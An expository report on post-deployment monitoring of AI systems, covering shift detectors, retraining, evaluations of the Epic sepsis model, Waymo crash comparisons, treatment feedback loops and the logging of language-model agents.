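Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, tested shift detectors using 130,486 retinal images and a model that grades diabetic eye disease. The model's sensitivity for disease that needs a referral ranged from 50% to 79% between ethnic groups, so a change in the patient mix could greatly affect its overall sensitivity. The best detector was a second classifier trained to tell new images from old. With 500 images from each period for training and 500 for testing, it detected every shift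 towards poorer image quality or patients with other illnesses.

This conflicts with Rabanser and colleagues' earlier experiments, in which a second classifier detected only 21% of shifts with 100 images and 67% with 10,000, and tests on the model's own outputs did better at every sample size. The conflict is probably partly because a second classifier needs many training examples. The kind of shift also matters. Only the second classifier could detect a change in the share of men and women, and it needed 30,000 training images to do so 79% of the time. However, the grading model's sensitivity was 66% for both sexes, so missing this shift would have done a clinic little harm.

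In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested a drift detector on the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The detector checked for changes in the outputs of a model that predicted death in hospital within two weeks. It detected shifts when the patients were younger or came from nursing homes, and when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests. It did not detect a shift when two hospitals adopted a more sensitive test for heart damage. The changes in ordering lowered the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease by 0.12.

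Whether a detector finds a shift can depend on the period it covers. Subasri and colleagues detected no shift when they compared the pandemic as a whole with earlier data, but when they used a rolling 14-day window, they detected one in April 2020, during the first wave.

These studies repeatedly found that larger samples make detectors more sensitive and that a model's own outputs provide a useful signal with little extra work. However, the Ontario and Toronto studies share software and several authors, so their results are not fully independent. Koch and colleagues found that shifts towards rarer ethnic groups were easier to detect. Kore and colleagues saw the same pattern for age but the reverse for inpatients and outpatients, which they could not explain.

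### Whether an alarm means lost accuracy

In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether alarms correspond to harm. They altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring them or changing their brightness, and ran them through two public models. One monitor compared the internal numbers from which a model computes its outputs, and another compared the outputs. With 200 images from each set, the internal monitor raised an alarm for 97% of the alterations and the output monitor for 52%. Both raised false alarms in 3–7% of tests on unaltered images.

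Badea and colleagues next changed the model's internal numbers in ways that its final step ignores, so every output stayed the same. The internal monitor raised an alarm in all six of these tests, and the output monitor in none. The internal monitor's high detection rate is therefore weaker evidence that it is useful, because some of its alarms may concern changes that affect no patient.

The researchers also tested whether the size of a signal could predict the size of the harm. The average change in the model's probabilities predicted the rise in the Brier score, which is the mean squared gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes. The typical prediction error was 0.007, compared with 0.015 for assuming average harm. For losses in AUROC, though, this signal did worse than assuming average harm, and one based on the internal numbers did best. A deployer therefore has to decide which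 kind of loss matters before choosing a monitor. Neither of the two models reached the quality level the researchers had set in advance, but in two better models the internal numbers could also change without affecting the outputs.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector designed to ignore harmless shifts. It generates plausible variants of a model and raises an alarm if they disagree with the original more often on new cases than on old ones. Nguyen and colleagues report few false alarms for harmless shifts, and detection rates for harmful ones comparable to those of standard methods. The detector's guarantees depend on assumptions about the shift, because no label-free detector can distinguish between worlds A and B from the previous section.

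### False alarms and fair comparisons

Many experiments run a detector once for each shift in the data, but a detector in use runs repeatedly. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring with census data on people's incomes. Each day, the detectors compared a new batch of cases with fixed reference data. The table gives the average number of days with a false alarm when nothing had changed.

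| Cases per day | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index above 0.2 | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Second classifier | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

A ward that used the stability index on 50 patients a day would get an alarm every day. Singh also gradually increased people's ages in the data, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then raised an alarm on up to 90% of the days with drift, and the second classifier on up to 46%. Singh writes that a Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the tables show the same number of false alarms with and without it.

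Another test, the maximum mean discrepancy, compares many variables at once. It detected almost none of Singh's shifts, but Kore et al. and Subasri et al. used it successfully. This is probably because they applied it to a model's outputs or to compressed images, whereas Singh applied it with default settings to 14 raw variables, only one of which had changed. Rabanser et al. had also found the test weak on raw data.

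Comparisons are fairer when every detector has the same false-alarm rate, because a detector that raises constant alarms misses no shifts. *What Changed?* (2026) tried to tune detectors that track a model's errors so that they raised no alarms on unchanged data. Two common ones, DDM and EDDM, raised false alarms at every setting. A third, Page–Hinkley, avoided them only at a setting where it missed every shift in one of the benchmarks. The paper's own detector made no mistakes, but the test used only ten random versions of each data stream.

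Rankings also depend on choices unrelated to the detectors themselves. According to *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026), rankings change with the model whose errors the detectors track. Researchers disagree about how long after a shift an alarm still counts as correct, and whether repeated alarms about the same shift count as false. A deployer should therefore be wary of published rankings and test a detector on its own records, once unchanged and once with the kind of shift it is worried about added.

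### Text and language models

Text classifiers can lose accuracy quickly when people start writing about new events. *Zero-Training Temporal Drift Detection for Transformer Sentiment Models* (2025) tracked models that classify the sentiment of social media posts. Accuracy fell by up to 23.4% during the pandemic and by up to 15.6% in the week of the 2020 US election. The models' confidence fell less, by up to 13.1% and 7.7% respectively, so a deployer who monitored only confidence would probably have underestimated the problem. The paper reports a detection rate of 100% for its own method and 25% or 75% for four others, which suggests that there were very few test cases.

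New detectors tend to look best in the papers that introduce them. For example, Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues (2025) report in *Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection From Deep Learning Representations in Real-Time* that their detector beat earlier methods in 15 of 17 cases across several types of data.

Detection within a single conversation is harder. *Joint Detection of Fraud and Concept Drift in Online Conversations with LLM-Assisted Judgment* (2025) tested detectors on 400 dialogues, 316 of which changed course at a request that annotators had marked. The best detector compared each message with a collection of normal messages. It flagged 93% of the dialogues that changed course, typically two messages after the request, but also 35% of those that didn't. When it instead compared messages with earlier ones in the same dialogue, it wrongly flagged 99% of the unchanged dialogues.

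*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) set its detectors to raise false alarms in no more than 5% of unchanged sessions. The best detector caught only 6.7% of the real changes. In a separate set of longer dialogues, the detectors that could meet the 5% limit caught at most 11%. The language models' answers in those dialogues got worse as the conversation grew, even when the researchers had changed nothing, so the detectors had no stable baseline.

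A deployer can also put the same questions to a language model at intervals and compare the answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) did this before and after training that made a model's behaviour worse. A single overall score would have missed the change, which was concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour. Letting the model reason for a few hundred tokens before answering also hid most of the drift. Deployers should therefore test a model with the settings their staff use, and report each kind of behaviour separately.

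### Recalibrating and retraining

The mildest repair is recalibration, which uses recent outcomes to adjust a model's probabilities without changing how it ranks patients. It suits a common kind of decay, in which the probabilities become less accurate but the ranking stays about as good. Guan and colleagues describe a study that found this decay in seven models that predicted acute kidney injury over nine years.

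When the invented hospital's intake became healthier, patients with a predicted risk of 20% had a true risk of about 11%. Recalibration would correct the prediction, but if the software still pages a nurse at the same stated risk, it will page less often and miss more of the patients who deteriorate. The hospital therefore has to reconsider the alert level when it recalibrates. Recalibration also cannot help if the software has begun to rank the wrong patients highest. For example, recalibrating Badea and colleagues' models did not change their AUROC.

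Retraining can correct the ranking, but it is less clear when and how to retrain. Guan and colleagues cite a study of 1.83 million hospital discharges in Maryland, in which models that predicted death stayed effective for more than a year before gradually declining. Retraining such a model every month would bring little benefit and would risk introducing an error each time.

In the Toronto study, retraining after an alarm worked better than retraining at fixed intervals and, during the pandemic, better than leaving the model unchanged. Subasri and colleagues report an AUROC gain of 0.44 over the unchanged model. Since AUROC cannot exceed 1, the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than chance, yet the paper gives values of 0.75 to 0.87 for individual disease groups. The direction of the result is therefore more believable than its size. The researchers also seem to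 have chosen the retraining settings on the same 18 months in which they measured the gain, which would make it look larger than a hospital should expect.

Vaquet and Hinder (2026), in *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, found that restarting a model after a drift alarm can increase its errors. They generated 500 artificial data streams of each of four types, each with one abrupt change. Their models learned from every new case, and an alarm made a model start again from scratch. Restarting helped when the change was severe. With the mildest type of change, models that restarted after a correct alarm made more errors than models that kept learning, and even a perfectly timed restart brought no clear improvement.

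The experiments covered 36 combinations of data, model and detector. More false alarms were associated with more errors in 26 of these and with fewer errors in two. The results apply most directly to models that learn continuously, because a fixed model cannot adapt on its own. They still suggest that a severe change justifies a quick response, while a mild one leaves time to investigate.

Retraining can also make a model less accurate for patients unlike those in the new data. When Subasri and colleagues trained their model on more data from community hospitals, its predictions for academic hospitals steadily got worse. Training for too long on recent patients also made the model forget what it had learned from earlier ones. A provider's update trained on other customers' data could therefore make the invented hospital's alerts less accurate. The acceptance test should include cases from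 previous years to reveal any forgetting.

Sometimes the problem should be fixed outside the model. Vaquet and Hinder cite earlier work showing that updating a model can do harm if the data have only become noisier, because what the model has learned is still valid. If a faulty blood pressure monitor causes false alerts, the hospital should replace the monitor. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* advises hospitals to look for the cause of an alarm before choosing a correction. The experiments don't test this step, because retraining started automatically and nobody had to find the cause or decide whether to switch the software off.

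Retraining on the hospital's own outcomes carries a further risk. When staff treat a patient in time after an alert, the records count that patient as a false alarm. A model trained on these records will learn to predict a lower risk for similar patients, and may stop flagging the patients whom the alerts helped. The Toronto experiment could not reveal this problem because it replayed old records, and no doctor or nurse had acted on the model's predictions.

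## Field studies that compare predictions with real outcomes

A field study examines a system while an organisation is using it, with its real users, data feeds and delays. Researchers compare the outputs the system produced at the time with what happened afterwards. Unlike a replay of old records, the result describes actual use, but it is harder to interpret because the people who receive the outputs also affect the outcomes.

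### How to carry out an outcome analysis

The invented hospital starts with its alert log, which should contain every risk score and its time, the software version, and whether a nurse received a page. A clerk adds the time of any emergency transfer or death on a ward. The hospital also counts the patients who appear in only one of the two sources, because leaving them out can make the software look better than it is. Suppose a fault in the data feed leaves 300 patients without a score, and 40 of them deteriorate. If the software flags 368 of the other 460 patients who deteriorate, its sensitivity is 80% among patients with a score but 74% among all 500 who deteriorate.

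Next, the hospital decides which scores to count. A score that rises after a doctor has called intensive care is accurate but too late to be useful, so the analysis should exclude scores recorded after the event or, better, after staff recognised the problem. To compare the results with the acceptance test, the hospital also has to use the same unit of analysis (patients or individual scores) and the same time limit between a score and an event.

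The hospital can then measure discrimination, or how well the scores separate sick patients from well ones. It uses the AUROC to measure this across all alert levels, and sensitivity and positive predictive value for the level in use. It also checks calibration. If 500 patients have a predicted risk of about 30%, around 150 should deteriorate, give or take 20. If only 90 do, either the software's risk estimates are too high or staff have prevented some deteriorations. The hospital also needs to repeat both checks for subgroups such as older patients.

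Comparing the software's current results with its acceptance test shows whether it still performs as it did when the hospital approved it. Software that does may still not be worth having, and the hospital can check this by comparing it with a baseline, such as a nurse's manual score on the same patients.

When outcomes take a long time to arrive, an earlier outcome can give warning of a problem. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* proposes, for example, checking how well software that predicts 30-day survival predicts 5-day survival.

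### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic patient records, released software in 2018 that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan compared its scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. They counted an alert when a score reached 6, a threshold within the range Epic recommended.

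| Hospital stays | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The software flagged 33% of the hospital stays with sepsis, and 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.63, although Healthcare Innovation reported that Epic's information sheet gave a figure of at least 0.76.

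The Michigan team also examined what the software added to staff judgement. The software flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not receive antibiotics within three hours of onset. The published figures imply that about 870 patients went without timely antibiotics, so the software flagged about 21% of the patients for whom an alert would have been most useful, compared with about 39% of those whom staff treated in time.

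Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had ignored the tuning hospitals do before using the software. It added that the software would likely have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

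A higher alert level would reduce false alarms, but the software would then miss more than the 67% of patients with sepsis that it already missed. The choice of level cannot explain the low AUROC, which is calculated across all levels, though local tuning might have raised the AUROC. The 183 patients count in the software's favour, but staff would have had to respond to about 38 flagged stays for each of them. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked the software to a 4% reduction in sepsis mortality. Mortality is closer to a hospital's objective than accuracy is, but this link does not show that the software caused the reduction.

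The dispute was partly about how to label sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Singh objected that billing practices differ between hospitals and that clinicians sometimes miss sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* concedes that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently.

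Later evaluations of the same version gave similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies totaling 922,754 cases and found an AUROC of 0.65, with very large differences between hospitals. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the software did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once.

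Another Michigan team found a likely reason for the gap between good and bad results when it analyzed data from 77,000 adults, as described in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The AUROC was 0.87 with scores from the whole stay, 0.62 with only the scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria, and 0.53 with only the scores from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the software was partly detecting tests and treatments that clinicians had ordered because they already suspected sepsis.

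#### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Version 2 sent the alerts while version 1 ran silently, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. The AUROC was 0.65–0.84 for version 1 and 0.82–0.92 for version 2. When the researchers used only scores from before staff first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, version 2's AUROC was still 0.80–0.90.

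The four systems needed very different settings to catch 60% of cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert level for 60% sensitivity (scale of 0–100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

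A hospital that copied another's alert level could therefore miss many more patients or get many more false alarms. The last row covers patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic considers the scores unreliable at that stage. If Michigan counted these patients as missed, its sensitivity would be 42% instead of 60%.

The comparison may favour version 2, because Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if staff ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, and an alert can prompt both. But the share of patients with sepsis did not change noticeably after the switch, and version 2 performed similarly in a test elsewhere in which clinical staff could not see its scores. In that test, reported in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found an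 AUROC of 0.86 across 31,951 stays in the Boston area.

That figure counts each stay once, using its highest relevant score. When Tuttle and colleagues instead checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed a high score within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the positive predictive value fell from 14.5% to 4%. Half of the patients without sepsis left within five hours, while those with sepsis typically stayed nearly a week. Short stays give the software fewer chances to raise a false alarm, which improves the per-stay result.

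Wong and colleagues also analysed individual scores and found a much higher AUROC for sepsis within 12 hours, at 0.75–0.85. Unlike the Boston hospitals, the four health systems in their study had tuned the software to their own patients. The Boston analysis also compared patients at the same hour of their stay, which is a harder test because the fact that most sepsis appears early can't raise the software's AUROC.

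Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to reduce the burden on staff, but this can reduce the alerts' value. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later, more useful alerts.

The Boston data also show why subgroups matter. At the same alert level, the software flagged 35% of sepsis patients under 34 and 67% of those over 69. It wrongly flagged 1% of the younger patients without sepsis and 32% of the older ones. The AUROC was 0.86 overall but only 0.75 for the oldest group, so some of the overall figure probably comes from ranking old patients above young ones, which a doctor could do without software.

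Neither evaluation of version 2 measured whether patients had better outcomes. A hospital should still check which version it has, because Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

Detecting a slow decline in performance takes years of data. Guan and colleagues describe a study of five models that predicted the risks of heart surgery. The study used UK records from 2012 to 2019 and found strong evidence that the models' performance worsened. Because the researchers developed the models for the study, it cannot show how surgeons' responses to the predictions would have affected the results.

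### Driverless taxis and human drivers

Waymo has recorded outcomes from its driverless taxis over several years of use. It reports that by the end of June 2026, its cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number it would expect if human drivers covered the same distance in the same areas. In an older edition of the data, Waymo specifies that the human crash rates are for surface streets, which excludes freeways.

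The company publishes the reductions, from which the approximate numbers of crashes follow.

| Type of crash | Reported reduction | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% (841 fewer) | 1,025 | 185 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% (357 fewer) | 435 | 80 |
| Serious injury or worse | 95% (55 fewer) | 58 | 3 |

The figure for serious injuries is based on only about three crashes. Allowing for chance, it is compatible with a true reduction of about 85% to 99%. The other two figures are based on far more crashes.

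An independent comparison reached a similar conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers from 2021 to 2024 (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The study compared 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles with crashes in 222 billion miles driven by people (Carrier Management, 2026). The rates were 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, according to Smart Cities Dive. But more than four fifths of the miles Waymo now reports were driven after the study period.

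The result depends heavily on what counts as a crash. Companies have to report collisions involving driverless cars to the federal government, but people often don't report minor ones to the police. According to *Rise of the machines*, the study's abstract, the IIHS researchers therefore read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. Only 22% of the 736 crashes they examined, which involved several companies, met this standard. If the same share applied to Waymo's driverless crashes, the company would have had about 290 in total, or 5.8 per million miles, and counting all of them would have made it look worse than human drivers.

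#### Objections to the baseline

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Waymo's cars did not use freeways during the study period, although freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. If the human crash rate includes freeways, the effect on the comparison depends on their share of human miles. A share above 22% would lower the human rate and make Waymo's advantage look smaller than it is. The study also cannot show how the cars would perform on freeways. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

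The Inquirer also objects that driverless cars often travel empty, so a collision has fewer people to injure. This weakens IIHS's finding of an 81% reduction in injury crashes, but has much less effect on the 68% reduction in all reportable crashes.

The average also combines cities with different results. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and slightly more in Austin, where the sample was small. Inconsistent police reporting may explain some of the variation, according to Streetsblog USA (2026). The baseline is an average over human drivers, including drunk and drowsy ones, which is appropriate for estimating what happens when robotaxis replace ordinary traffic. Testing whether robotaxis drive as well as a sober, attentive professional would require a stricter baseline.

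A low crash rate also does not measure harm that involves no collision. In March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Such incidents rarely appear in the data that companies must report, according to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries*. More miles of driving would not correct this omission, so a city that wants to know about blocked emergency vehicles has to collect those reports separately, for example from its ambulance service.

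### When staff prevent what the software predicts

A robotaxi's driving leads directly to its crashes or safe journeys, but the hospital's software works through staff, who can prevent the events it predicts. Earlier calculations assumed staff prevent 50 deteriorations a month, which only slightly lowered the measured accuracy. Suppose they instead prevent half of the 400 that the software correctly flags.

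| | Deteriorates | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
| No alert | 100 | 7,900 | 8,000 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Because 200 patients have avoided a death or an emergency transfer, the hospital records 300 events instead of 500. Sensitivity appears to fall from 80% to 67% (200 of 300), and positive predictive value from 20% to 10% (200 of 2,000), although the software is as accurate as before.

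The hospital would get the same table if only 300 patients had been at risk that month, the software had missed a third of them, and the alerts had prevented nothing. The hospital can't tell from the table whether this or the first explanation is right, so it doesn't know whether to repair the software or keep it as it is.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect with a published hospital model. They relabeled some untreated patients as treated after an alert and removed some of the bad outcomes that followed. The model's measured AUROC fell sharply, although its predictions had not changed. In another simulation, when alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, the measured positive predictive value was about 65% below its true value.

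The share of unflagged patients who stay well is more robust, at 7,900 of 8,000 in both of the hospital's tables. Ansari and colleagues prove that this figure stays correct if the software influences care only through its alerts. That condition fails if nurses start checking unflagged patients less often.

Good calibration after deployment can also mean that a model is not helping. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that if a model's predicted risks are right both before and after people start using it, it has not changed treatment in any way that affects outcomes. For example, if 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% still deteriorate after nurses have responded to the alerts, the response made no difference. The proof assumes that nothing else has changed. In practice, if patients are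 sicker than before, that could cancel out a real benefit and leave the model well calibrated.

### When a harmful prediction comes true

The opposite problem arises when a prediction leads staff to withhold care. Van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of a medical centre that offers radiotherapy to patients with advanced cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, the centre decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients would have benefited from it.

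With invented numbers, the effect might look like this:

| | Patients | Alive at six months if the centre treats everyone | Alive at six months if it follows the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Fast-growing tumours | 100 | 50 | 30 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, but the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the two groups now differ more. A centre that monitored only AUROC would conclude that the model had improved.

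Van Amsterdam and colleagues show how a change in AUROC can distinguish harm from benefit in a simplified setting. The setting has two groups of patients, all treated the same way before the model arrived, and the mix of patients stays the same. If everyone received the treatment before and only patients with a good outlook get it now, a rising AUROC means that the model did harm. If nobody received it before and high-risk patients get it now, as with the hospital's extra care after an alert, a falling AUROC means that the model helped. The hospital's AUROC, treating the alert as a yes-or-no prediction, falls from 0.82 to 0.74 when staff prevent the 200 events. But drift can also lower AUROC, so the rule is of little use when patients or treatments are changing.

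Retraining can make the harm permanent. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model used to ration ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. The model gives patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so they do not get ECMO and more of them die. After retraining on those deaths, the model puts their chance at 0%. If ECMO improves, the hospital will not find out that the treatment could now save some of these patients.

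### Outcomes that are missing for a reason

Sometimes a decision prevents anyone from learning what the outcome would have been. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 loan applications and refuses the 2,000 that its model recommends refusing. Of the 8,000 people who get loans, 320 (4%) default, but the bank doesn't know how many of the refused applicants would have defaulted. If 20% would have, the model identified 400 of 720 future defaulters, or 56%. If only 5% would have, it identified 100 of 420, or 24%, and the bank refused 1,900 people who would have repaid.

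To estimate the default rate among applicants it would normally refuse, the bank could lend to a random 100 of them. If about 20 defaulted, the standard error would be four percentage points, small enough to rule out a true rate of 5%. At a loss of $5,000 per default, the experiment would cost about $100,000, less the interest from those who repaid. Smaller loans would reduce the cost, but people may repay them more reliably than large ones.

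The sepsis studies have a similar gap. Wong and colleagues' definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated counts as not having had it. If the software also missed that patient, the miss counts as a correct prediction.

### Remedies and what they cost

#### Withholding alerts at random

The most direct way to measure the software's true accuracy is to hide its alerts for a random group of patients. If the hospital did this for 10% of its admissions, the group would include 1,000 patients a month, and the software would flag 200 of them without alerting staff. About 40 of those 200 would deteriorate, so the hospital would again measure a positive predictive value of 20%, with a standard error of 2.8 percentage points after one month and 1.6 after three.

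If staff can prevent half of the events they are warned about, withholding alerts for patients in that group leads to about 20 avoidable deteriorations a month. Ansari and colleagues consider withholding alerts a serious ethical problem once they have become part of normal care. Withholding them is easier to justify before then, while nobody knows whether they help.

The same group would also show whether the alerts reduce deaths and transfers. If staff prevented 200 events a month, one month would usually be enough to detect the benefit. If they prevented only 50, the hospital would need about 16 months for an 80% chance of detecting it. As in a staged release, nurses might check patients without alerts less often, which would make the alerts look more beneficial than they are.

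#### Introducing the system in stages

Assigning whole wards avoids that last problem. The hospital can switch on the alerts ward by ward, in random order, and compare wards with and without them in the same month, so that a flu outbreak affects both groups. This is easier for staff to accept because every ward eventually gets the alerts, but the comparison ends when the last ward starts. In their 2023 preprint, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomising groups of caregivers as the best test of whether a model is safe to use.

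Patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes, so this design needs more of them. Suppose the hospital has 20 wards with 500 patients each, and 1% of the variation in outcomes is due to differences between wards. The 10,000 patients then provide only as much information as about 1,700 independent ones:

10,000 ÷ (1 + 499 × 0.01) ≈ 1,670

Balcarcel and colleagues add that trials can take years, and the patients or the model may have changed by then. Researchers can also use trials that assign the system at random to answer broader questions about how people work with AI.

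#### Adjusting for treatment

Ansari and colleagues propose a calculation that does not require withholding alerts. The hospital needs an estimate of how many patients would have deteriorated without the software. If that number is 500, then

true positive predictive value = (500 − 100) ÷ 2,000 = 20%

true sensitivity = 1 − 100 ÷ 500 = 80%

The 100 are the events among patients without an alert. The simplest estimate of the 500 is last year's count, but it is valid only if nothing else has changed. A more general method is to estimate how many events the additional treatment prevented and add them to the 300 the hospital recorded. Suppose 400 patients a month received an urgent medical review before the hospital introduced the software and 1,200 do now, and each review lowers the risk of deterioration by an average of 25 percentage points. The 800 additional reviews then prevented 200 events.

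These results depend on the estimate of 25 points. If the hospital estimated 15 instead, it would conclude that the software had prevented 120 events and that the true positive predictive value was only 16%. The hospital could easily underestimate the figure, because doctors review the sickest patients first, and these patients often do badly even when the review helps. It can adjust for how sick they were, but only as far as its records describe it, and it cannot test whether it has adjusted enough.

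The method's estimates were close to the true figures in simulations, but the researchers had designed the simulated data to fit its assumptions. It also works only for yes-or-no outcomes and a single prediction per patient, so the hospital would have to reduce its repeated scores to one per stay. Adding treatment as another input to the prediction model seems simpler but can make matters worse, because treated patients are usually sicker and the model may learn that treatment raises the risk.

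As an easier check, Balcarcel and colleagues suggest recording how often clinicians follow the software's recommendations. If measured accuracy falls while clinicians rarely act on the alerts, successful treatment is unlikely to be the cause. If clinicians act on most alerts, the hospital should check whether the software has been preventing events before deciding to abandon it.

#### Asking experts to review cases

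Clinicians can read the notes of treated patients and judge whether the patients would have deteriorated without treatment. They can also look for cases that the records missed, such as untreated sepsis. In *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026) discuss such reviews for systems that write or grade clinical text, and recommend hiding the AI's verdict from the reviewers and including a random sample of the cases it did not flag. Hiding the verdict matters because wrong AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists in a mammogram study they cite.

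The samples have to be large. If two clinicians each reviewed the notes of the same 300 unflagged patients, at ten minutes per patient, the review would take 100 hours in total. If they found three cases of untreated sepsis, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 2.9%, or between 16 and 230 of the month's 8,000 unflagged patients.

Reviewers also disagree with each other. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three specialists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts. The specialists reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful, so the auditor's measured accuracy depended on whose judgement the researchers used. Judging what would have happened to a patient without treatment is even harder, because no later event can prove a reviewer right or wrong.

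## Monitoring language models and agents in live use

The hospital can count how many alerts preceded a death or an emergency transfer, but it has no similar measure for the notes that version 2 of the software writes. Two nurses could write different notes about the same patient and both be right, so the hospital cannot score a note against a stored answer. It also cannot judge a note by the patient's outcome, because the outcome depends on much more than the note.

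Language models also have open-ended uses. Suppose version 2 lets nurses type questions about a patient. The hospital tested it on questions about laboratory results, but within a month nurses may be asking it to work out drug doses or draft letters to families, tasks for which the hospital has no pass mark or baseline. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues expect people's questions to keep changing as they gain experience with a model, so the first month's requests are a poor guide to later ones.

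As with the alert software, the vendor may replace the model without notice and keep the same product name. The vendor may also edit the hidden instructions that the model receives with every request. The hospital can accidentally change the model's behavior too, such as by redesigning the record templates that the model reads.

Agents also carry out long chains of actions. If version 3, which orders blood tests by itself, takes 20 steps per run and has a 1% chance of a mistake at each, about 18% of its runs will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99²⁰). Many of these mistakes won't be visible in the final order.

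### What a deployer can record

The basic evidence is a log of every request and response. It should include the patient data and instructions that the software added to the nurse's question, the settings, and the model version the vendor reported. Without the added data, nobody can tell whether a wrong note came from the model or from a wrong entry in the patient's record. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about systems that look up documents before they answer, where a deployer has to measure the search and the writing separately because either can cause a poor answer.

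The nurse's next action is also evidence. She may save the note unchanged, rewrite half of it, ask for another version or give up. These signals are very easy to collect, but they are ambiguous. Researchers at Stanford University studied about 250,000 conversations with Claude, Anthropic's language model, and found that friction between people and the model was common but often productive, because it pushed people to clarify what they wanted. A parallel study at the University of Oxford found that people pushed back more in conversations where Claude refused or disagreed. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) summarises both. A nurse who argues with the software may have found a mistake, or the software may have correctly flagged a dose as too high. A rise in retries is therefore a poor measure of quality on its own, but it is a reason to read some of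 the conversations.

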